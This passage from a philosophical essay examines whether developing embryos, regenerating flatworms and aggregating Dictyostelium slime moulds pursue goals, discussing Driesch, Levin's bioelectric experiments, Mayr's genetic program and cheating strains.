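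Some philosophers and biologists hold that genes represent the bodies they help to build, but this is more controversial than the claim that brain states represent the world. The evidence Okasha uses against Mayr is also a problem for his own proposal. If a gene's effect depends on the cell around it and on conditions outside, it is hard to pick out any state of the genes alone that represents a frog. Okasha accepts that his proposal might exclude development. In that case, he says, the processes biologists have called goal-directed would not form a single natural kind, and the tadpole's growth might share little with the rat's pressing except the label.

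## The embryo and the regenerating flatworm: whether the formation of a body pursues a goal

A fertilised egg has no brain and does not want anything, but it usually develops into a normal animal of its species. This regularity is weak evidence of a goal, since a clockwork toy also does the same thing every time someone winds it. Biologists have learned more by disturbing development and seeing whether the animal still develops normally.

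### Half an embryo, a whole larva

In 1888 the embryologist Wilhelm Roux killed one of the two cells of a frog embryo with a hot needle. The other cell grew into half an embryo, as if each cell held the machinery for one side of the body. In 1891 Hans Driesch shook two-cell sea urchin embryos until their cells separated. A separated cell at first divided as it would have beside its neighbour, and formed half of a hollow ball, open on one side. Then the opening closed, and many of these cells grew into complete larvae that were smaller than usual.

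Cells from four-cell embryos could do the same. Driesch also pressed embryos between glass plates, which made their cells divide in a flat layer, but the embryos still became normal larvae after he released them. Biologists use the term "regulation" for this ability to make up for missing or displaced parts. It looks like both plasticity and persistence, because the embryo can reach the same result from an unusual start and can return to normal after a disturbance.

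Regulation has limits. The first two divisions of a sea-urchin egg run from top to bottom, so each of the four cells gets some of the upper and some of the lower material. The third runs across and divides the upper material from the lower. When Sven Hörstadius later separated the upper and lower halves of embryos, an upper half usually formed only a hollow ball covered in tiny beating hairs, while a lower half could form a larva with a gut. Roux's result depended on leaving the dead cell attached. When J. F. McClendon removed one of a frog embryo's two cells completely in 1910, the other developed into a whole embryo.

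Driesch came to believe that no machine could do what his embryos did. A machine consists of different parts in a particular arrangement, he reasoned, so neither half would have everything it needs if the machine were cut in two. He concluded that a non-physical agent guides development, and called it entelechy, after Aristotle's term. The argument does not apply to machines whose parts each contain a full set of instructions, and biologists now know that nearly every cell has a complete set of genes. But genes alone do not explain the result, because the same cell, with the same genes, would have made half a larva if its neighbour had stayed. Something must make the cell's development depend on whether the neighbour is there.

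### Tadpoles with displaced jaws

Laura Vandenberg, Dany Adams and Michael Levin published a related experiment on the frog *Xenopus laevis* in 2012. They caused facial defects in embryos and measured the shapes and positions of their facial parts as the tadpoles grew. Over the first few months, misshapen and misplaced jaws and gill arches became more normal. Parts of a tadpole's face also move in ordinary growth, but the misplaced ones moved differently. In *Bioelectric networks*, Levin describes the organs as taking new paths and covering different distances, as needed, to produce a normal frog's face.

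If each organ made a fixed movement, one that began a millimetre too far to the left would end up just as far off. The experiment therefore suggests that something corrects the organs' positions. *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles* reports that the earlier work did not establish how a tadpole detects a defect or what starts the remodelling. Its title also indicates that some facial defects are static, so the ability to correct them has limits.

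### Flatworms that grow two heads

Planarians are small freshwater flatworms. A piece cut from the middle of one normally grows a new head at its front end and a new tail at its back. Channels called gap junctions let electric charge and small molecules pass directly between the worm's cells.

Oviedo, Morokuma and colleagues (2009), in *Long-range Neural and Gap Junction Protein-mediated Cues Control Polarity During Planarian Regeneration*, blocked these channels with octanol, a kind of alcohol. According to Rorot (2026), in *Looking for keys in model organisms*, the experimenters cut off the tail and part of the body, put the worms briefly in water containing octanol, then left them to regenerate in ordinary water. In some worms they also cut the nerve cords along the underside, because signals from an existing head can travel along these cords and prevent another from forming. Many worms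 grew a second head, either in place of the tail or out of the side, and some grew a third.

The change persisted when experimenters cut the two-headed worms again in plain water. The pieces regrew two heads, and did so again in later rounds, according to the review *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration*. Leftover octanol cannot explain this. *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* reports that the drug is undetectable after worms have spent a few hours in clean water, and that it does not alter their genes.

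Durant, Morokuma and colleagues (2017), in *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients*, then found that treated worms with only one head had also changed. According to the Allen Institute's summary of the work, 25 per cent of the treated worms had two heads and 72 per cent had one. The one-headed worms seemed unaffected at first, but when the researchers cut them up, the pieces again produced two-headed and one-headed worms in the same ratio.

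The Scientist quotes Durant and colleagues' finding that these one-headed worms did not differ from untreated worms in their tissues, in the activity of key genes that distinguish front from back, or in the distribution of their stem cells. However, the pattern of voltages across their cell membranes had changed. Two-headed worms occasionally appear without any treatment, but much too rarely to account for a quarter of the worms. *Bipolarity in planarians is not induced by space travel* mentions four from a single culture of another species.

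### A goal written in a genetic program

Ernst Mayr argued that the goal of development is in a program, by which he meant information, arranged in advance, that controls a process and leads it towards an end. In an embryo, the program is in the genes and is a product of natural selection. A falling stone and a cooling piece of iron also reach an end state, but only because of the laws of physics.

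This definition of a program covers much more than embryos. Mayr himself counted the hidden weight in a loaded die as a simple program, because it makes the die tend to land on a particular number. But a loaded die comes to rest much as a marble does in a bowl, so the definition does little to exclude the marble.

Ernest Nagel raised a similar problem when he objected that Mayr would have to give the kick of the knee reflex a goal. A defender of Mayr could accept this. When a standing person's knee starts to buckle, the same thigh muscle stretches and the reflex tightens it, which helps to keep the leg straight. The doctor's hammer triggers this response when nothing needs correcting, much as a towed noisemaker diverts a torpedo. This is a good answer, but it relies on the feedback between the muscle's length and its contraction, not on the wiring being inherited.

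Biologists also have reasons to doubt that genes alone act as a program. The historian of science Evelyn Fox Keller argued in 2000 that whatever directs development is spread across the whole cell. In fruit flies, for example, the mother places molecules made from her *bicoid* gene at one end of the egg, and the head forms there. If she lacks a working copy of the gene, her offspring develop without heads, even if they inherit a working copy from their father.

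The treated flatworms add to these doubts, because the outcome changes permanently while their genes stay the same. A supporter of Mayr could compare the worm to a computer, which can give a different result from the same program if someone changes the stored data. That seems fair, but it means that part of what determines the end state is in the data rather than the genes.

Levin (2024), in *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body*, goes further and questions whether the genome determines anatomy at all. Planarians have reproduced by splitting in two for some 400 million years, building up mutations as they did, and cells in the same worm can have different numbers of chromosomes. Yet the worms regenerate extremely well. He adds that nobody could predict from the frog and axolotl genomes whether a larva made from cells of both would have legs.

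These examples establish less than Levin wants. We may be unable to predict the mixed larva only because we know so little about how genes act. Flatworms also provide evidence that genes matter a great deal to the final shape. In *Gap Junctional Blockade*, octanol made worms of one species grow heads shaped like those of other species, but within several weeks the worms had remodelled them into the shape normal for their own species. Presumably their genes were at least partly what made that return possible.

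### A target shape held by groups of cells

According to Levin, a group of cells stores a target shape, detects how far the body is from it, and makes changes until the difference disappears. He calls the body a collective intelligence, using William James's definition of intelligence as the ability to reach the same goal by different means. In one of his examples, newts with unusually large cells make kidney tubules of the normal size out of fewer cells, and if the cells are large enough, a single cell bends around itself to form the tube.

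Levin's *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* describes the target shape as a set point, like a thermostat's, that experience can change. After a stag injures an antler and sheds it, the antlers that grow in later years can have an extra branch where the injury was. Some tissue in the scalp must therefore keep a trace of the wound's location for months. On this view, a brief dose of octanol changes the flatworm's set point from one head to two.

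The flatworm's voltage pattern resembles a thermostat's setting in some ways. A brief treatment changes the pattern, the worm later regenerates differently, and Durant said that reversing the electrical signals could undo the change. The pattern can also differ from the body's current form, as a thermostat's setting can differ from the room's temperature. A treated worm may have the altered pattern but still have only one head.

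In *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025) argue from this mismatch that the pattern cannot simply reflect the body as it is, so it must represent the body the worm would grow if cut.

But a stored state can determine a future result without being a target. A signalman can set the points on a railway for the branch line hours before a train arrives. Their setting then differs from the route the last train took and determines the route of the next one, but it does nothing to bring back a train that has gone the wrong way. For the voltage pattern to be a set point, the difference between the pattern and the actual body would have to drive the growth.

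The evidence for that is weak. An intact worm with one head and the altered pattern does not start growing a second head, whereas a thermostat would act at once on a gap between the temperature and its setting. Perhaps only a wound switches the correction on. But after cutting, nearly three-quarters of the pieces grow one head again. If their target was two heads, most of them stopped without reaching it. Chis-Ciure and Levin leave out this one-headed majority when they say that such worms give rise to two-headed ones. The constant ratio fits better with an undecided state, in which a cut leads to two heads about a quarter of the time.

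### Measuring how much searching an organism avoids

Chis-Ciure and Levin also propose a measure of biological intelligence that does not depend on finding a set point. They compare the cost of reaching a goal by blind search, *τ*<sub>blind</sub>, with the cost to the organism, *τ*<sub>agent</sub>:

*K* = log₁₀(*τ*<sub>blind</sub> / *τ*<sub>agent</sub>)

*K* is 0 for something that does no better than chance, and each extra unit means the organism is ten times more efficient. For example, an amoeba following a chemical gradient can cover a tenth of a millimetre in about 100 seconds. Random crawling would take an estimated 17,500 seconds, which gives a *K* of roughly 2.2.

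Their flatworm figure comes from a different experiment from the one with two heads. Maya Emmons-Bell and colleagues reported in 2019 that barium chloride destroys most planarians' heads within three days. If the worms stay in the solution, they grow new heads that tolerate it, and these are complete by day 37. About 2,700 gene transcripts are more or less active in the new heads than in normal ones. Chis-Ciure and Levin reason as follows:

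1. Suppose that tolerance needs the right change in only ten of these 2,700 genes. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten.
2. A headless piece of worm has about 100,000 stem cells. If each tried a new combination every 30 hours, trying them all would take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds.
3. The worm took 37 days, or 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds.
4. *K* is therefore log₁₀(6 × 10²⁷ / 3.2 × 10⁶), or about 21.

They call this estimate very conservative, but they in effect assume that only one combination works. Suppose one in a million worked. A blind search would then need about a million attempts, which 100,000 cells could make in ten rounds of 30 hours. That is less than 13 days, so *K* would be slightly below zero and the worm would have done worse than chance. Nobody knows how many combinations work, so we can learn little about the worm from the figure of 21.

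Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that *K* is only as good as the blind search used for comparison. A high *K* also need not mean that any searching took place. If a burglar would need a million attempts to find the right key, an owner who opens the lock on the first attempt with her own key has a *K* of 6. The worm's genes might likewise respond to barium through connections that were already there, because the poison disturbs cells in much the same way as some more familiar stress.

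### Local rules without a stored target

The rival explanation is that nothing in the embryo or the worm stores the final shape. Each cell responds to conditions around it, and a normal body results because evolution has favoured responses that work well together. In 1969 the biologist Lewis Wolpert showed how such rules could produce a complete pattern at any size. He imagined a row of cells that has to form a French flag, with equal bands of blue, white and red. Cells at one end keep the concentration of a chemical at *c*₀ and cells at the other end keep it at zero. If the row has length *L*, the concentration at distance *x* from the first end is

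*c* = *c*₀(1 − *x*/*L*)

Each cell turns blue if the concentration is above two-thirds of *c*₀, red if it is below one-third, and white in between. The blue band therefore ends at *x* = *L*/3 and the white band at *x* = 2*L*/3. In a row 300 micrometres long, the boundaries are at 100 and 200 micrometres. If someone cuts the row in half and the new end holds the same concentration as the old one did, the boundaries move to 50 and 100 micrometres. The result is a complete flag at half the size, much like Driesch's small larvae, although no cell has compared the overall pattern with a target.

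Planarians seem to use rules of this kind. *Bipolarity in planarians* describes an experiment in which researchers blocked a protein called β-catenin, and a large piece of worm grew a head at its rear wound as well as its front one. Roughly, β-catenin activity makes a wound grow a tail, and without it the wound grows a head.

*Neural control of body-plan axis in regenerating planaria* argues, from a computer model and cutting experiments, that the overall direction of the nerve fibres in a piece of worm controls which end becomes the head. The nerves in a two-headed worm presumably run towards both heads, so a piece from the middle would also grow two heads. The two-headed form could then survive many rounds of cutting without any separate memory, because each body passes on its own nerve layout.

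This explanation works less well for the treated one-headed worms, whose tissues looked normal. Their altered voltage pattern must make some difference when they are cut, but it may act at each wound separately, making a head more likely there. In that case, the pattern need not represent the number of heads on the worm.

Vandenberg, Adams and Levin's explanation of their tadpoles is also partly local. They suggested that the parts of the face measure their positions relative to nearby organs and adjust them. Each part might then need a standard for its distance from its neighbours, but no cell would need a map of the whole face.

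### An experiment with a third head

The number of heads would be good to test, because cells at a single wound could not detect it without signals from elsewhere in the worm. An experimenter could take worms that reliably regrow two heads, cut pieces from the middle, and graft a head from another worm onto the side of each piece. If the cells hold a target of two heads and correct towards it, only one of the two wounds should grow a head, because the graft already supplies the other. If each wound follows its own local signals, both should grow heads, giving the worm three.

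An existing head can suppress new ones through the nerve cords, which might look like counting. The experimenter should therefore place the grafts at various distances from the wounds and cut the nerves in some pieces. A suppressing signal should have less effect from far away or through damaged nerves. If the cells instead correct towards a total of two heads, they should reach it wherever the extra head is, as long as some other route for signals remains. The third heads that some worms grew in the octanol experiments are only weak evidence for local signals, since the drug may have upset any target the worms had.

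An experimenter could run a similar test on tadpoles by displacing an eye but leaving the nostril beside it in the right place. If the nostril moved to restore its usual distance from the eye, that would suggest that the organs adjust only to their neighbours. If the organs follow a map of the face, the nostril should stay where it is.

Even if local rules fully explained development, it could still have a goal in the wider sense. *E. coli* has no map of its food, but its movement up a gradient meets the criteria of persistence and plasticity to some degree. An embryo that makes up for a lost cell meets them better. It is a further question whether flatworm tissue has a stored target, and the experiment with the third head would show whether it does.

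### Whether talk of goals explains anything

DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, argue that the capacity for goal-directed behaviour needs explaining and does not itself explain anything in biology. Outside human thought, they say, natural selection explains it. In their example, someone who says that a wound heals because the body has the goal of healing cannot predict when healing will fail, for instance because a tumour forms. A biologist who knows the signals that pass between the cells is more likely to predict this.

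They allow that people, and perhaps some other animals, represent goals in their minds. In other cases, they say, a goal explains something only if we can connect it with a detectable feature of the system other than what the system ends up doing. Otherwise, if a stem cell died instead of maturing, we could say that dying was its goal.

Levin's hypothesis about the flatworm tries to provide such a feature. If someone could predict from a worm's voltages how many heads it would grow when cut, the supposed goal would be more than a description of the result. DiFrisco and Gawne could reply that the voltages would then explain the result as part of a mechanism, and that calling them a goal would add nothing. This seems right if the voltages only select one path of growth, as railway points select a track. But if they work like a set point, calling them a "target" adds the expectation that the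 tissue will compensate for disturbances nobody has tried yet.

The science writer Philip Ball defends the idea that all organisms are agents. In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, he says that only some defenders of agency regard it as beyond the reach of mechanism or natural selection, and that he is not one of them. He compares agency to photosynthesis, which is real even though we can describe it as molecules absorbing light and passing on electrons. He also thinks natural selection leaves much unexplained. It may explain why foxes chase hares, but not why a hare turns left at a particular moment, and the usefulness of hands does not explain how an embryo grows one.

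Ball is right that an evolutionary explanation does not replace an account of how the embryo works. DiFrisco and Gawne can agree, since they also want an account of the mechanisms. They disagree with Ball about whether agency explains anything more once we have both explanations. Ball hopes for a general theory of how organisms set goals and choose between them, which would be worth having, but a sea-urchin cell that makes a whole larva does not obviously choose anything.

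Ball's other main argument is that biologists often speak of cells correcting errors, for example in copying DNA, and that there can be no errors without goals. But a heart that stops pumping has failed at its function, and we can say so without claiming that the heart has a goal. The same may be true of a cell that copies its DNA wrongly.

Bourrat and Barron (2026) take a more practical view in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*. They say that explanations by goals can be shorter than step-by-step ones and can suggest how something might work, but they also carry risks. The flatworm research fits this view quite well. The idea of a stored target gave researchers a reason to cut up worms that looked normal, and the surprising result holds whether or not the idea is correct.

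### From flatworms to minds

Levin and his colleagues use the flatworm results to support the larger claim that living things without brains have cognition. By Rorot's account, they first treat the electrical activity of the worm's cells as information, then treat cells and whole organisms as information processors of the same general kind. A feature found in the worm, such as memory spread over many cells, can then also apply to other systems.

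Rorot warns that this reasoning can become circular. Biologists already know that electrical signals carry information in brains. If they infer from this that the signals do the same in a flatworm, they cannot then use the flatworm as independent evidence about brains. He thinks this is less of a problem for the flatworm research than for the claim that plants have something like synapses, because the flatworm research has led to experiments that could provide independent support.

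He also warns against assuming that a structure has only one function. The octanol experiments are open to this mistake, since gap junctions carry small molecules as well as electric charge. Blocking them with octanol disturbs both, so an altered voltage pattern afterwards might partly reflect some other change.

*Mind Everywhere*, which defends Levin's approach, grants that simple kinds of goal-directedness, such as homeostasis, might be best explained without mentioning agency or intelligence. Levin describes the regrowth of a body as homeostasis of its anatomy, with the target shape as the set point. By that description, a flatworm could store a target shape and correct towards it, and this would not show that its cells think.

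If there is a goal in these cases, it seems to belong to whatever group of cells is developing as one body, even if that group begins as a single cell. When Driesch shook a two-cell embryo apart, one such group became two, and each cell could make a whole larva. The goal is probably not the animal's, because a tadpole swims towards food but does nothing to move its own jaw into place. Nor does it seem to belong to each cell individually. Driesch's cells made whole larvae only after they were separated, so if each cell had that goal, both would fail in every normal embryo.

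## The slime mould: when many separate cells act as one

*Dictyostelium discoideum* is an amoeba that lives in soil. Its cells feed and divide alone and come together only when they starve, unlike the cells of an embryo or a flatworm, which have never lived apart. It is a cellular slime mould, quite different from *Physarum*, which is a "true" slime mould. Winfree (1980), in *The Aggregation of Slime Mold Amoebae*, describes a true slime mould as one monstrous cell with many nuclei. Because *Dictyostelium* cells start out separate, we can ask at what point, if any, the group has a goal that its members lack.

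### From amoebae to spores on a stalk

The amoebae eat bacteria. When the bacteria run out, tens of thousands of cells, sometimes as many as a million, gather into a mound. The mound stretches into a finger, which topples over and becomes a slug. Washington University in St. Louis' *Close family ties keep cheaters in check, study finds* (2011) describes how the slug then crawls towards heat and light until it reaches a suitable spot, where its back end spreads out and its front end rises. The front then lengthens into a stalk, and the cells behind flow up it and form a ball of spores at the top.

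The stalk cells die. They make up about 20 per cent of the total according to Medina, Shreenidhi and colleagues, in *Cooperation and conflict in the social amoeba Dictyostelium discoideum*, and 20 to 30 per cent according to *Kin Discrimination Increases with Genetic Distance in a Social Amoeba*. The survivors benefit greatly, because a slug can cross gaps in the soil that would stop a single amoeba, and spores on a stalk are more likely to stick to a passing animal. Medina and colleagues describe an experiment in which fruit flies spread more spores from intact stalks than from ones the experimenters had knocked over.

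### A signal that moves out while the cells move in

The amoebae find each other by means of cyclic AMP (cAMP), a small molecule that they release when they are starving. It works like this:

1. A cell releases a pulse of cAMP, which spreads through the surrounding water.
2. A neighbouring cell detects the rise in concentration and crawls towards the side where there is more.
3. The neighbour also makes cAMP and releases a pulse of its own, which reaches cells further out.
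4. For a few minutes afterwards, the neighbour hardly responds to cAMP. Meanwhile, an enzyme that the cells produce breaks down what they have released.
5. The next pulse arrives, and the cell takes another step inwards.

The fourth step keeps the cells from turning back. Once a wave has passed a cell, the highest concentration is further out, so a cell that still responded would follow the wave away from the centre. According to *Oscillatory cAMP cell-cell signalling persists during multicellular Dictyostelium development*, cells move up the gradient only while the concentration is rising. Places that begin with slightly more cells attract still more, and the amoebae soon form branching streams that flow into the centre. Like *E. coli*, the amoebae move up a gradient, but they make the gradient themselves.

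### Does a special cell start it?

Waves that spread from a centre suggest that something there is sending them. In the 1950s and 1960s the biologist Brian Shaffer proposed that the centre paces the whole process with regular impulses. In later models, special pacemaker cells produce these impulses.

Keller and Segel (1970), in *Initiation of Slime Mold Aggregation Viewed as an Instability*, showed mathematically that gathering could begin among cells that were all alike. Suppose that a few more amoebae than usual happen to be in one place. They release more cAMP, which attracts more amoebae, which release still more. Two things work against this: the cells also wander at random, and cAMP breaks down. In the simplest case, where each cell releases cAMP at a constant rate, the clump grows if

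*D*₁*f* / (*D*₂*k*) > 1

where *D*₁ is how strongly a cAMP gradient attracts the cells, *f* is how fast each cell releases cAMP, *D*₂ is how vigorously the cells wander and *k* is how fast cAMP breaks down. Below 1, chance clumps disperse. Above 1, an even spread of cells is unstable, like a ball on top of a hill, and any small clump can set off the gathering.

John Bonner's laboratory had just found that the amoebae's sensitivity to cAMP and their rate of producing it both rise about a hundredfold around the time gathering begins. Suppose the left-hand side is 0.002 in well-fed cells. A hundredfold rise in either quantity alone would bring it to 0.2, and the cells would stay evenly spread. If both rose a hundredfold and nothing else changed, it would reach 20.

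The simplified model had two obvious faults, which Keller and Segel expected a fuller version to correct. It predicted centres infinitely far apart, and it did not produce pulses. The model also predicted that amoebae at the same density would start gathering later in a smaller drop of water, and Theo Konijn had reported such delays. But pacemaker cells could also explain the delays, since a smaller drop contains fewer cells and so is less likely to include one that starts early. Keller and Segel claimed only that special centres were unnecessary, not that there were none.

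Evelyn Fox Keller returned to the dispute in a 1983 essay, *The Force of the Pacemaker Concept in Theories of Aggregation in Cellular Slime Mold*. She recalled that biologists had adopted pacemaker models as if they settled how the cells begin to gather, although nobody had identified pacemaker cells in *Dictyostelium discoideum*. She thought that people find it natural to explain order by a central governor, and that scientists risk reading into nature the kinds of stories they already like. Pacemaker models were also easier to solve, but she suspected that the preference for central control had influenced which mathematical tools people developed.

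Biologists had better reasons than this account suggests to look for single "founder" cells that begin the gathering in *Dictyostelium*, because Shaffer had described such cells in a related species, *Polysphondylium violaceum*. Keller's point is more persuasive about what happened next, when biologists usually started from the idea that *Dictyostelium* had these cells, though it still needed testing.

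Later experiments mostly support her side. In 2010 Thomas Gregor and colleagues filmed pulses that kept coming from the same place even as individual cells moved in and out of it. They also found that an isolated cell pulses regularly when there is enough cAMP around it, and only occasionally, at random, when there is less. *From intracellular signaling to population oscillations* describes individual cells as noisy and excitable, so a small stimulus can trigger a full pulse. In its model of a population, these irregular cells fall into a shared rhythm without a leader.

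The cells are not all alike, though. According to *Adenylate cyclase A amplification and functional diversification during Polyspondylium pallidum development*, the most food-deprived cells release the first pulses. This is compatible with the other findings, because if the hungriest cell were removed, the next hungriest could take over. *Controlling periodic long-range signalling to drive a morphogenetic transition* shows both circular and spiral waves of cAMP in starving cells. A spiral wave keeps going by circling a central point, so it doesn't need a cell there to restart it.

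*A critical-like collective state leads to long-range cell communication in Dictyostelium discoideum* explains that if all the cells follow a leader, one cell's deviations from the common movement should be independent of its neighbours' deviations. If neighbours influence each other, the deviations should be correlated. But *Dictyostelium* cells relay the signal to their neighbours wherever it began, so correlated deviations would not show that the first pulse came from an ordinary cell.

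### Who has the goal of gathering?

Even if a pacemaker did start the waves, that would not show it had the goal of gathering the cells, since it might only be releasing cAMP. Each amoeba, the group as it gathers, and the slug are more plausible candidates for having a goal.

Each amoeba moves towards other cells and keeps doing so if something pushes it aside. But amoebae also collect around the tip of a glass needle that leaks cAMP. This suggests that an amoeba's goal is more cAMP, which it usually finds where there are other amoebae, much as *E. coli* climbs a gradient of a chemical it can't eat. Gathering would then be all or part of the movement's function, but not the cell's goal.

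The group also shows a kind of persistence, because its cells gather again if someone breaks up the mound and scatters them. This is weak evidence that the group has a goal of its own, since cells that each followed the same local rule would also regather. Local rules might also explain what the flatworm's cells do.

The size of the groups is better evidence. In 1999 Debra Brock and Richard Gomer described counting factor, a set of proteins that starving cells release. A large stream of cells accumulates more of it, which makes the stream break up into smaller groups. Mutants that lack it form enormous groups, and their fruiting bodies (the stalks with their spores) tend to fall over. This looks like negative feedback on the number of cells in a group, which is not a property of any one cell. If so, the group controls its size before it becomes a slug.

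The case for a goal is much stronger once the slug has formed. In 1940 Kenneth Raper cut slugs into pieces and found that the pieces could make small but complete fruiting bodies. Even a piece from the front, whose cells would normally all have become stalk, could make spores in roughly the usual proportion if it first crawled for a while. Driesch found something similar when he separated the cells of a sea-urchin embryo.

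The slug's steering also depends on its whole body, which is transparent and acts as a lens. It focuses light from one side onto the other, and the slug turns away from the brighter side and so towards the lamp. Under mineral oil, which bends light more than the slug does, the body no longer focuses the light, and slugs crawl away from the lamp. The amoebae supply all the force, but it makes more sense to say that the slug is heading for the light than to say that each of its hundred thousand amoebae is.

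Biologists disagree about how the cells in a slug stay together. *Oscillatory cAMP cell-cell signalling* holds that the cAMP pulses continue after the cells have gathered, while *Collective cell migration of Dictyostelium without cAMP oscillations at multicellular stages* reports that the cells move as a group without them. We can attribute the goal to the slug without settling this, just as people could say that a salmon was heading home before anyone knew how it found the way.

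### Choosing, or running through a routine

Newman, Benítez and colleagues, in *Agency in the Evolutionary Transition to Multicellularity*, doubt that agency passes steadily upwards from the single amoebae to the slug. They describe the separate amoebae as exploring like individual agents. In the streams, the cells move mainly by bulk flow, as a liquid does. The slug's movement then depends partly on individual cells again, because different groups of cells inside it respond to different signals and rearrange themselves.

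Newman and colleagues use "agency" to mean something more demanding than having a goal. An agent's behaviour must begin with the agent itself and be in some sense optional. An amoeba that divides when it reaches a certain mass is carrying out an evolved routine, which is useful but involves no choice. Embryonic cells that sort themselves by stickiness have even less freedom, since they settle into place much as a ball rolls to the bottom of a slope.

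One proposed way to distinguish agency from an evolved routine is to put cells or groups of cells into situations their ancestors could never have met. For example, a slime mould slug could be made to cross an artificial surface with a texture unlike any soil. If the cells repeatedly find new and suitable ways of behaving, this would count as evidence of agency, because they cannot have evolved a routine for that situation.

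An old routine can work in a new place. In 2020 Luke Tweedy and colleagues reported that *Dictyostelium* amoebae can find their way through small mazes, a task their ancestors never faced. The cells break down the attractive chemical as they go. In a dead end they soon use up the supply, while more keeps arriving along the route to the exit, so the concentration rises more steeply in that direction. The cells can therefore solve the maze by moving up the gradient as usual. An experimenter would have to rule out every explanation of this kind before concluding that the cells had invented something.

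Newman and colleagues accept that no finite number of experiments would convince someone who thinks earlier causes determine everything an organism does, and they disagree among themselves about how far agency is real. We can say that a slug has a goal without settling this. A routine can include corrections, and a slug that turns back towards the light after an obstacle has the goal of reaching the light, whether or not it could have chosen otherwise.

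Building a stalk may not require a group. A single amoeba of *Protostelium*, a distant relative of *Dictyostelium*, secretes a stalk, climbs it and turns into a spore at the top. In *Dictyostelium*, some cells become the stalk and others climb it, which creates a conflict that *Protostelium* does not have.

### Unity of purpose

Evolutionary biologists often describe an organism as if it were an agent trying to survive and leave offspring. Okasha argues that this makes sense only if the organism has what he calls unity of purpose. Its traits must have evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, so that they do not work against each other. He compares the organism to a person, whose goals must be more or less consistent and whose actions must tend to further them. If her goals conflict too much, or her actions too rarely further them, we can no longer say what she is trying to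 achieve.

A slug whose cells all descend from one amoeba meets this condition well. The stalk cells die, but the spores carry the same genes, so genes that make some cells form a stalk can still spread. Natural selection can favour this sacrifice for the same reason it favours sterile worker ants that help their mother reproduce.

But *Dictyostelium* cells will also gather with unrelated neighbours. In 2000 Joan Strassmann and colleagues mixed strains from a wild population and found that they readily built fruiting bodies together. In half of the mixtures, one strain supplied more than its fair share of the spores, and so less than its share of the stalk. Biologists call such a strain a cheater, though the term doesn't imply that an amoeba intends to deceive. Genome Biology's *This amoeba is a cheater* (2000) adds that the more effective cheaters build stalks normally when they are on their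 own.

A small difference in two strains' shares of the spores can mean a large difference in how many of their cells die. Medina and colleagues describe a mutant, *chtB*⁻, that makes a normal fruiting body by itself but produces nearly 60 per cent of the spores in an equal mixture with a wild strain. Suppose the mixture contains 100,000 cells, of which 20,000 die forming the stalk. If the mutant produces 60 per cent of the 80,000 spores, 48,000 of its 50,000 cells become spores and only 2,000 die, compared with 18,000 of the wild strain's cells.

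A strain can gain an advantage by sending fewer of its own cells into the stalk or by causing its partner to send more. Medina and colleagues give percentages for both, which would work out as follows in a mixture with 50,000 cells of each strain:

| | Spores from A | Spores from B | Stalk cells | A's share of spores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither strain cheats | 40,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
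| A sends fewer of its own cells | 45,000 | 40,000 | 15,000 | 53% |
| A makes B send more | 40,000 | 35,000 | 25,000 | 53% |

The two kinds of cheating are hard to distinguish by counting only the proportion of each strain among the spores. The stalk would be smaller if cheaters held back their own cells, and larger in the other case. Mixtures seem to produce more spores in total, which suggests that cheaters hold back their own cells, but measurements of the stalks have given conflicting results.

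Slugs that mix strains don't travel as far as single-strain slugs with the same number of cells. This may be because cells from each strain compete to stay out of the front, where they would become stalk, or because the strains stick together poorly.

Yet a mixed slug still crawls towards the light and still puts its spores on a stalk. Its cells share an interest in getting to a good place but conflict over which of them will die there. Okasha allows that unity of purpose can break down partly, and the mixed slug is a good example. We cannot say whose offspring it is trying to leave, so it would be misleading to treat it as an agent with the overall goal of leaving offspring. But it can still have the goal of reaching the light without its cells sharing all their interests, just as a ship can be heading for port while its crew disagree about wages.

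### Why cheaters do not take over

Some mutants cannot make a stalk and depend on their partners to make one. If they spread through a whole population, no stalks would form. Such mutants evolve easily in the laboratory, but biologists have screened thousands of wild samples without finding any.

The main reason seems to be that wild slugs are rarely very mixed genetically. Medina and colleagues report average relatedness within wild fruiting bodies of 0.86 to 0.975, on a scale where 0 means the cells have mixed at random and 1 means each fruiting body is genetically uniform. Gilbert, Foster and colleagues concluded in *High relatedness maintains multicellular cooperation in a social amoeba* that relatedness in the wild is too high for destructive cheaters to spread. Cheaters would mostly be grouped with other cheaters, with no cells to build the stalk.

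Cheaters can also suffer when they do find a partner. Medina, Larsen and colleagues (2024) found that the shared stalks were shorter and worse for spreading spores (*In the social amoeba Dictyostelium discoideum, shortened stalks may limit obligate cheater*). A related species, *Dictyostelium purpureum*, avoids much of the conflict because different strains start to gather together but then sort themselves into separate slugs, each mostly a single strain.

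In *Cheating does not explain selective differences at high and low relatedness*, Saxer, Brock and colleagues (2010) kept mixtures of eight wild strains for ten rounds of gathering. When relatedness was high, the same strain won in all twelve populations, and when it was low, three strains predominated in all twelve. Differences in cheating did not account for these results. A strain may do well without cheating because it grows faster or survives better, so its success alone does not show that the group lacked unity.

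### Genes and ant colonies

Similar conflicts occur inside a single body. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry an X chromosome with genes that kill sperm carrying a Y. These males make far fewer sperm than usual, and all their offspring are daughters, who inherit that X. This helps the chromosome spread but hinders the fly's reproduction. Okasha says the fly has a partial disunity of purpose, because its courtship helps it reproduce while its sperm production works against this.

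Only the fly looks for a mate, and the chromosome does not have a rival goal of spreading. If a male's surviving sperm never reached an egg, the chromosome would not try anything else. Like the genes behind the ant-lion's pit, it benefits from what happens without pursuing it.

An ant colony is a better candidate for a goal-directed whole than a chromosome is. If someone blocks a trail to food, the foragers soon establish another, even though no single ant directs them. By the criteria of persistence and plasticity, the colony has the goal of collecting food. The workers that never reproduce resemble the cells in a slime mould's stalk.

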